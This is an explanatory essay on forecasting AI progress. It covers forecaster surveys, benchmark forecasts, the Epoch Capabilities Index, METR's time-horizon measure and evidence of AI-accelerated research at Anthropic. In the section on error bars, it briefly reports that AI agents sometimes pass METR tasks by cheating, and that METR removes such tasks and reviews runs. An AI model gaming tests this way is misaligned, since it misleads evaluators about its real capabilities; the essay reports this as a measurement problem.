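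Four months of argument hardly changed anyone's mind on these risks, according to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*.

The short-run results have not settled the matter. People who did well on the 38 questions were about as worried about the long run as people who did badly, and all the correlations were close to zero. Superforecasters and experts were also about equally accurate overall, though the experts did better on AI.

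This is a weak test of who understands AI, because the accuracy scores combine AI questions with others on energy, bioweapons and nuclear weapons. A participant could have gained an advantage by forecasting MATH accurately and lost it by misjudging the price of hydrogen. More of the tournament's questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1 percent chance, and the experts gave it 9 percent.

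## A 2025 survey whose test forecasts came close

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to forecast where AI would stand a year later, and 421 responded. They predicted test scores much more accurately than the forecasters of 2021 and 2022 had. Of their five median forecasts, two were almost exact, two missed by 7 and 13 points, and one was 20 points too low.

The organisers recruited respondents through Twitter, a mailing list and their own networks, according to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025), so most respondents probably already followed AI closely. Epoch AI, which analysed the results, reports that 73 percent had some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Respondents also expected advanced AI unusually early. Half thought that machines would do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than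 human workers by 2030, and 90 percent thought they would by 2040. Three-quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

| Test | What it tests | Best score given in the survey | Median forecast | Best score by end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | open-ended machine-learning engineering | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
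| SWE-bench Verified | fixing real faults in Python software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | simple tasks on a desktop computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | very hard mathematics with checkable answers | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

RE-Bench comes from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. A system scores 0 if it leaves the starting code unchanged, 1 if it matches a standard set by human experts, and above 1 if it beats that standard. The result of 1.13 covers only five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks other, untested leading models might have scored higher. OSWorld's makers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so its first and last scores are not strictly comparable.

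### FrontierMath before and after o3

The FrontierMath forecast appears to be one of the most accurate because it combines two groups that erred in opposite directions. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that raised the best score from 2 to 24 percent. Epoch AI found that the median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about ten points too high afterwards. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, AI Futures Project, which helped score the survey, ranks 138 people who forecast before the announcement and 275 who forecast after it. A different mix of early and late respondents would have produced a different median.

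The later group may have judged the coming year's progress well but started from too high a number. The 24 percent came from OpenAI's own testing, but Epoch AI, whose results decided the question, never measured o3 above 18.7 percent. Going from 24 to about 50 percent adds 1.15 to the log-odds. The same increase from 18.7 percent gives 42 percent, almost exactly the actual result.

### Cybench and SWE-bench Verified

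Epoch AI sees two main mistakes in the explanations a few dozen respondents gave for their Cybench forecasts. Some reasoned from how hard the tasks seemed instead of extending past scores. Many also expected companies to keep good results quiet, because a system that wins hacking competitions might be able to carry out real attacks and would attract scrutiny.

The organisers also mistakenly gave the best existing score as 35 percent, because they did not know that a US government institute had already measured 45 percent for OpenAI's o1. The median respondent expected the log-odds to rise by 1.1. The same rise from 45 percent would have given a forecast of 71 percent, so the outdated starting score accounts for about half of the 20-point miss.

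The respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. They argued that coding suits reasoning models, that companies tune their systems to this test, and that scores climb quickly on the steep part of an S-curve. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right and finds it slightly puzzling that scores did not end up closer to 90 percent.

Here, too, the starting score may partly explain the error. Some respondents started from the 72 percent reported for o3, which AI Digest did not count because o3 had five attempts at each problem. The best eligible score that December was 62 percent. Together, all the models Epoch AI has run on the test have solved 87 percent of its problems, so the forecast also required one system to do slightly better than all of them combined.

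### Revenue

The respondents did much worse at forecasting the combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. Their median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the answer. Between 70 and 87 percent of those ranges contained it for the five tests, but only 58 percent did for revenue.

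Part of the miss again came from an outdated starting figure. The survey gave current revenue as $4.7 billion, using an August figure for OpenAI, when the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given $22 billion if applied to the true total. The rest of the miss came from underestimating growth, which was 4.8-fold.

Revenue has no ceiling and was growing several-fold a year, so linear and exponential forecasts differ widely even one year ahead. According to AI Digest's figures, OpenAI's revenue rose from $1.3 billion in October 2023 to $3.6 billion in August 2024, and Anthropic's rose from $100 million in September 2023 to about $1 billion at the end of 2024. If both companies had kept adding the same amount each month, the three companies' combined revenue would have reached about $9 billion by December 2025, compared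 with about $25 billion if both had kept multiplying their revenue by the same factor each month.

The median of $16 billion lies between the two. The typical respondent seems to have expected compound growth, but at a slower rate than in the recent past, and many wrote that they assumed growth of two to three times a year. The slower rate could reflect exponential growth bias or a reasonable doubt that companies could keep growing so fast. The exponential forecast was the closest of the three but still too low.

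### Skill, selection or a short horizon

The respondents forecast test scores well, but there is little sign that this was because they were good at extending trends. FrontierMath was less than two months old when OpenAI announced o3, so it had no trend to extend. On the other three tests scored in percentages, scores moved through the middle of the range in 2025, where even a straight-line forecast can do well over a single year.

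The forecasts may also have come close because the survey attracted people who expected rapid progress, and progress in 2025 was rapid. But the most optimistic respondents were no more accurate than the rest. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to forecast higher scores than those who expected them later, and their forecasts were slightly less accurate, by a margin that could easily be chance. Most of the respondents who expected such machines after 2030 still expected them by 2040, so the survey doesn't show how sceptics would have done.

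Selection probably also helped because people who fill in a long survey about AI for fun tend to know the latest scores and methods, and many of the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did not. The announcement of o3 moved the median FrontierMath forecast by about 40 points, far more than any difference in outlook is likely to explain.

Ajeya Cotra came third in the survey, with forecasts made about a week before the announcement. She writes in Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts were too high for nearly every test except FrontierMath, and far too low for revenue. She points out that this is the opposite of the conventional wisdom that people underestimate test scores and overestimate how useful AI will be.

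### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a continuously updated version of the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built from many tests. By 2026 it covered 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that connects the index to a single test:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, or ECI. D is the test's difficulty, the capability at which a model should score 50 percent. The slope α determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI chose the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, has an ECI of 130 and GPT-5 has an ECI of 150.

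Scores on two equally difficult tests can rise at very different rates as models improve. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model therefore needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20 to 80 percent on WeirdML, but only 13 on ARC-AGI. At the end of 2025, the best ECI score was rising by 15.5 points a year. At that pace, going from 20 to 80 percent would take 27 months on WeirdML and ten months on ARC-AGI.

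A forecaster extends the ECI in a straight line and reads the predicted score off the test's curve. In January 2026 Cotra started from the highest ECI at the time, 154 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and predicted 169 for the end of the year. An ECI of 169 corresponds to about 85 percent on the original three tiers of FrontierMath, but she lowered her forecast to perhaps 80 percent because she expected progress to slow near the ceiling.

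Her reading can be checked against an older score. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, GPT-5 scored 25 percent with an ECI of 150. A curve through 25 percent at 150 and 85 percent at 169 has a difficulty of about 157 and a slope of about 0.15. This curve gives 38 percent at an ECI of 154, compared with the actual best score of 40.7 percent at the end of 2025.

This linear thinking works because the index measures capability on a scale where progress has been roughly steady. It works least well on new tests that every model fails, such as MATH in 2021. Epoch AI warns that near 0 and 100 percent, models with a wide range of capabilities get much the same score, so early results are little help in estimating a test's difficulty or slope.

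### Forecasts for 2026 and the scores so far

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a new survey in January 2026, and Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, copied several of its questions. One was about FrontierMath Tier 4, a harder set of problems that Epoch AI added in the summer of 2025. The best score was about 5 percent in July 2025. In December it was 18.8 percent, according to Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI*.

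A straight line through those two scores reaches about 52 percent by the end of 2026, and an S-curve reaches about 89 percent. In February, the median bet on Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* was between 60 and 70 percent, and traders saw a 4 percent chance of a score of 90 percent or more. In September, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent.

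Epoch AI had revised the problems in the meantime, which may account for some of the jump. But the log-odds rose by about 0.3 a month in late 2025 and almost 0.6 a month in 2026, so even a forecaster who chose the right kind of curve would have guessed too low. By June, traders on Manifold put the chance that the best scores on both Tier 4 and the easier tiers would pass 80 percent during the year at 99 percent.

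Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many disciplines, have risen more slowly than scores on FrontierMath Tier 4. When Phan and colleagues introduced the test in early 2025, the best score they reported was 8 percent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, though the model could use tools, which may explain part of the gain. The log-odds rose by about 1.9 a year, compared with 5.7 a year on FrontierMath Tier 4 since its launch. Someone who knew exactly how fast AI in general would improve would still have needed to know how quickly scores on each test rise as AI improves.

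Cotra's forecasts for 2026 also look too low. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she judged in August that AI was progressing through the tasks she had listed 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted. Mathematics was furthest ahead of her forecasts. She had given AI an 80 percent chance of solving the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and in July several systems got perfect scores. Video and logistics were roughly on schedule, and no AI was close to organising a wedding for 100 guests.

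Checking year-end forecasts in August biases the comparison toward finding them too low, because AI can beat a forecast at any time, but nobody can show that a forecast was too high until the year is over. Cotra also chose tasks that are easy to specify, and she thinks AI does better on these than on most tasks. Still, in January several people whose opinions she respects had told her she was probably too optimistic. Her forecasts were too high for most tests in one year and too low for AI in the next, which a fixed habit of linear thinking can't easily explain.

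### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) includes people with a wider range of views. It collects monthly forecasts from more than 330 computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in the AI industry, and from members of the public. According to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, 60 superforecasters take part.

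These experts have underestimated some test scores badly. In the panel's first three surveys in 2025, only 23 percent expected FrontierMath to be saturated by the end of 2030. Epoch AI declared FrontierMath's Tier 4 saturated in September 2026.

Late in 2025 the panel forecast scores on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected a best score of 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the section had only 15 problems at the time, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and 14 percent would have been about two. The forecast was too low, but a difference of three problems is too small to show reliably how much progress the experts had missed.

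Critics have twice objected to how the Forecasting Research Institute presented the panel's answers, first in a full report and later in a short summary. For one question, panellists predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The institute first presented the answers as the probabilities of the three outcomes. These differ, because someone who is certain that progress will be moderate may still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. After readers objected, the institute corrected both the full report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), and the post announcing it, *Introducing LEAP*.

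The other dispute was about ForecastBench, which compares AI forecasts with those superforecasters made in 2024. The institute's summary called superforecasters the group most bullish about AI, because their median date for AI to beat the 2024 forecasts was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that the summary left out a passage from the full report in which forecasters warn that the test favours AI, because it includes many questions about weather, sports and financial data and allows AI systems many attempts. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions. Even so, the passage it quotes shows that the word "bullish" suggests more faith in AI's judgement than many of these forecasters had, although the dates stand.

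The panel expects human-level AI much later than AI Digest's respondents did. In the spring of 2026, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert's midpoint estimate for the year was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047. The panel's definition is demanding because it requires one system to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

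In the same survey, panellists forecast the length of the longest software task AI could complete with 80 percent success, measured by the time a human expert needs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) puts that length at 1.5 hours in April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

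The panellists also forecast when AI would manage eight-hour tasks, and those answers fit poorly with their forecasts for 2026. If the task length keeps doubling at the rate the median expert expected for the rest of 2026, it will reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. If it instead grows by the same number of minutes each month, it will get there in the autumn of 2028. The median superforecaster answered 2028, which matches constant monthly growth, and the median expert answered 2030, which is later than either projection. However, many panellists may expect progress to slow down, and the median answers to the two questions need not come from the same people.

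## Task length, an AI measure that has grown exponentially

Most AI tests produce a percentage, which cannot grow exponentially for long. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, instead measures the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, defined as the time a human expert needs to do them. This length has no upper limit, and it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

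METR calls the measure a time horizon. A system with a 50 percent time horizon of one hour should succeed at half of the tasks that take an expert an hour. METR's chart of time horizons has become one of the best-known pictures of AI progress. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares it to Moore's Law. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project called the measure the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

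### From timed experts to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) starts with 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. One three-second task is to pick out the shell script from four file names. A 56-minute task is to work out the rules for converting data files to another format from examples, then write a program that does the conversion. Other tasks take up to 30 hours.

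METR then paid professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' completion times, which limits the effect of one very slow person. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable time. Excluding the very short tasks, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, so a 50 percent success rate is close to what the professionals achieved.

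Next, AI agents attempted each task about eight times. The researchers counted every attempt as a success or a failure and fitted an S-curve to each agent's results:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success and t is the length of the task. The fit determines h and β for each agent. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and p is 50 percent, so h is the time horizon. The formula has the same form as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, except that METR measures a task's difficulty in human time instead of inferring it from AI scores.

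The number β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that agents' 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50 percent horizons. If the ratio is five, β is about 0.86 with natural logarithms. An agent with a 50 percent horizon of one hour then succeeds on 80 percent of 12-minute tasks, 36 percent of two-hour tasks and 12 percent of ten-hour tasks.

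A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, though people often take it to mean that the agent can work alone for that long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at the horizon is also an average across tasks. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

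### From seven months to less than four

OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds. By the spring of 2025, OpenAI's o3 had reached 110 minutes, an increase of nearly twelve doublings. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of all the leading models' horizons and found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95 percent interval of 166 to 240. The 80 percent horizons doubled every 204 days.

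METR already suspected that growth had sped up. In January 2026 it published new estimates of the time horizon based on 228 tasks, including 31 of eight hours or more, up from 14. The doubling time since 2019 was still about seven months, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that growth in the time horizon became 40 percent faster in October 2024, shortly after the first reasoning models appeared.

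*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January update, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It forecasts a return to the old pace in 2026 or 2027. Developers had been moving computing power into reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error, and that shift has to slow once reinforcement learning uses a large part of the budget.

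The choice between these rates affects a forecast more than almost any other choice. The table projects a 16-hour horizon two years ahead at each rate. A working month is 167 hours.

| Basis of the estimate | Doubling time | Horizon after two years | In working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models since 2019 | 7 months | 170 hours | 1 month |
| Models since 2023 | 131 days | 760 hours | 4½ months |
| Tenfold growth a year | 3.6 months | 1,600 hours | 10 months |
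| Models since 2024 | 89 days | 4,700 hours | 28 months |

Everyone in the table thinks exponentially, and their forecasts still differ by a factor of almost 28.

Kwa and colleagues' extrapolation now looks too cautious. They expected AI to reach a horizon of one working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. If the horizon doubled every seven months from then, it would reach one working month in the spring of 2028, before their range begins, or in the summer of 2027 if it doubled every 131 days.

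### Schrittwieser's essay

The best-known argument that observers keep misjudging this growth is *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (2025), an essay by Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher who had worked on DeepMind's game-playing systems AlphaGo Zero and MuZero. The essay compares public discussion of AI to the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, when commentators treated a global outbreak as a remote possibility even though the growth in cases already pointed to one.

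Schrittwieser describes two ways people misjudge AI. Some see a system make mistakes and conclude that AI will never do that kind of work well. Others talk to two successive models, notice little difference and decide that progress has stopped.

The arithmetic supports his point about comparing models. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, a model released two months after another can handle tasks that are only 22 percent longer. Few users would notice that difference, but after two years of such releases the horizon would be almost eleven times as long.

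Schrittwieser extended METR's trend to predict that models would work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. He also predicted that at least one model would match human experts in many industries before the end of 2026, and that models would frequently outperform experts on many tasks by the end of 2027. *Are We Misreading the AI Exponential?*, a podcast interview with him, discusses what follows if task length doubles every three to four months.

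The eight-hour forecast came true early on METR's tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives estimates of 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Someone who extended the first two figures by adding the same number of minutes each month would have forecast a little under five hours for February 2026. Multiplying by the same factor each month would have given about nine hours, which is much closer but still too low.

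The forecast about human experts is harder to judge. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of economically valuable work. It has also found that agents do much worse when people assess their work as a whole than when an automatic test scores it. The forecast looks too optimistic if matching experts means doing their jobs.

Schrittwieser's eight-hour forecast succeeded, which is good evidence for extrapolation, at least over nine months. It is weaker evidence about why other people expected less. They may have had exponential growth bias, or they may have doubted the trend or whether METR's tasks resemble real work, and the essay does not separate these explanations. Schrittwieser's employer also benefits when people expect rapid progress.

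### Wide error bars and a shortage of long tasks

METR's 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. That range covers almost four doublings, or about 16 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days. Lee quotes METR's David Rein, who wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

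The upper limit is so high because a good estimate requires tasks that the agent fails. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, writes that Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and solved four of them reliably. The human times for long tasks are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

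Agents can also pass a test by cheating instead of solving the task. In January 2026 METR changed or removed some tasks, partly because they were easy to cheat on. It also uses software and human reviewers to look for cheating and rescores runs where necessary, but it may miss some cases.

Kwa and colleagues partly address the noise by noting that a sample of unusually easy tasks raises the estimates for all models together. They therefore trust the slope of the line more than any single point on it. If every estimate were twice the true horizon, the doubling time would be unchanged and a forecast date would move by only one doubling time.

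METR's January update shows the limits of this answer. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent. This made the line steeper and shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

Other tasks can produce a much larger difference. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They suspect that the SWE-bench annotators underestimated how long the easy problems take, which would make weak models' horizons look too short and growth look too fast.

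The time horizon has no upper limit, but METR can measure it only up to a point with its current tasks. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra now expects a horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of 2026. Nobody can check whether she is right with the current tasks, because they have saturated much as percentage-scored benchmarks do.

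The same shortage makes it hard to tell an exponential curve from other curves. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. METR does not fit an S-curve, because growth has shown no sign of slowing and the early part of an S-curve looks exponential. Small changes in the data could therefore move the estimated ceiling almost anywhere. This is a fair reason not to predict a ceiling, but there may still be one.

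### METR's tasks and tasks at work

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are too unlike real work. METR concedes much of this. Its tasks come with complete instructions and an automatic test, whereas most jobs involve other people, unclear goals and results that no program can score. METR also reports in its *Notes* that software maintainers would reject about half of the recent AI-written changes that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests.

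Unrealistic tasks might also distort the growth rate. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but their performance improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. This supports the trend only for tasks as messy as those in METR's collection, and even the messiest of those have a clear measure of success.

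Companies' own records are a better test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam calculates from company data that AI agents succeed 80 percent of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allows for vague or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates of METR's 80 percent horizon for the same models, extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google one.

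Much of this gap could come from how METR defines length. Its hired experts had never seen the software, whereas a company's staff know their own code. METR once compared the two groups on repairs to its own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. Agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted and worse than the maintainers' times did. If the same ratio holds at OpenAI, the 33-fold gap shrinks to between twofold and sevenfold.

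A constant gap would not matter much to a long-range forecast. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if each takes 131 days, real work would lag METR's tasks by less than two years. But Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80 percent task length rose far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend implies.

The success rates in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allow a rough check. The lower half of the table comes from drawing METR's S-curve through each month's two success rates, using task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the midpoints on a logarithmic scale).

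| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Task length at 50 percent success doubled about every five months, slightly slower than METR's trend since 2023, but task length at 80 percent success hardly grew. Naam and the people he criticises can therefore both be right about the same agents, which became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. The 80 percent figures are less certain because they extend a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes, and their agreement with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck.

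Something similar has happened on METR's own tasks. METR expects the trends at different success rates to be alike, and up to 2025 they were. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model has a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, a record at the time, and an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes, about the same as older models. The ratio between the two horizons is almost eleven, compared with the usual four to six.

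OpenAI's figures also depend on what researchers ask the agents to do. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports the company's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. If researchers learn what agents do well and delegate more of it, success rates will rise even if the model stays the same. If they respond to better models by delegating harder problems, the rates will understate progress. Success also depends heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

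In October, agents at OpenAI still failed about two-thirds of tasks of four to eight hours, which suggests they had not yet reached Schrittwieser's full working day.

### Hours are not units of capability

Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises a more basic objection. Claiming that AI capability grows exponentially requires a scale on which every step is the same size, as a degree Celsius is always the same difference in temperature. Lewis argues that no such scale exists for AI. Test results can show that one model is better than another but not how much better, because a small rise in a score may represent a huge gain in ability or hardly any. Lewis thinks that in some fields, such as scientific breakthroughs, any success would be transformative and a higher success rate would add little.

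Time horizons are measured in hours, but an extra hour need not always represent the same gain in ability. Going from one-hour to two-hour tasks might take a small improvement and going from one-month to two-month tasks might take a large one, or the reverse.

The same progress can look like it is speeding up or slowing down, depending on the units. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of a task. If its 50 percent horizon is h hours, its chance of getting through one hour's worth without such a mistake is 2^(−1/h). As the horizon doubles from one hour to 2, 4, 8 and 16, this chance rises from 50 percent to 71, 84, 92 and 96 percent. Each doubling adds more hours to the horizon than the last, but fewer percentage points to hourly reliability.

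The model is too simple to describe real agents, because it implies that 50 percent horizons are about three times as long as 80 percent ones, and the measured ratio is larger. But the Epoch Capabilities Index gives a real example of the same progress forming a straight line on one scale and an exponential curve on another. Naam reports that, among the models METR has tested, five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent horizon. At the end of 2025 the index was rising by 15.5 points a year, which implies a doubling about every four months.

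So Lewis is right that "AI capability grows exponentially" has no definite meaning without a choice of scale. The narrower claim that the length of METR's tasks doubles every so many months still holds, because it is measured in hours, which matter to someone who wants to know when an agent could take over a week-long project. A person who pictures steady progress will underestimate growth in task length but may predict an index quite well.

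METR also restricts what counts as a long task, so combining many short tasks doesn't lengthen the horizon. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A long task might be repairing a complicated system in which each fix reveals the next problem.

### Faster progress without faster growth in training compute

If task length depended only on training compute, forecasting it would only require forecasting spending and the price of computation. That would have worked for some years. *METR Time Horizons* cites Whitfill and colleagues' finding that training compute and time horizons had both grown three- to fourfold a year. If the two had kept growing at the same rate as each other, but spending had stayed flat while computation per dollar doubled every 1.7 years, a 16-hour horizon would reach only 36 hours after two years.

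METR found a case in which progress sped up for other reasons. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it examined Anthropic's internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models. It measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, wrote that it was confident the acceleration "was not due to an acceleration in the scaling of training compute". Training compute did not grow faster than before, though it could still have contributed to progress.

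The formula b × (1/T + 1/S) splits yearly progress between growth in computing power and better algorithms. By Ho and colleagues' central estimate, leading models gained 0.55 units of capability each year, 0.30 from algorithms and 0.25 from computing power. If that split also held at Anthropic, progress 1.9 times as fast would be 1.05 units a year. With computing power still contributing 0.25, the contribution of everything else would have to rise from 0.30 to 0.80. Someone who predicted Anthropic's training compute exactly but assumed that everything else would continue as before would have forecast little more than half of the actual progress.

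According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to Anthropic researchers' extensive use of AI in their own work, but stresses that this figure is very uncertain. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR gave these answers very little weight, partly because a faster employee does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

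There are other explanations for the acceleration. Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to account for much of it. This can be consistent with METR's finding about training compute, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. METR says that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look fast. It also says that the index favours tasks whose results are easy to check.

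Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

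The acceleration is also hard to see from outside the AI companies. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi writes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there was one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. METR's estimate of 1.9 includes unreleased models. Forecasters who rely on public scores may therefore be extrapolating a trend that has already changed inside the companies.

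Computing power remains important when AI assists researchers, because the assistants need chips too. In October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at the prices the company charges customers, 62 percent more than in September, and the heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth. If computation becomes cheaper, developers can run more of these assistants as well as train larger models, so the extended Moore's Law may affect AI progress in a way that forecasts based on training compute leave out.
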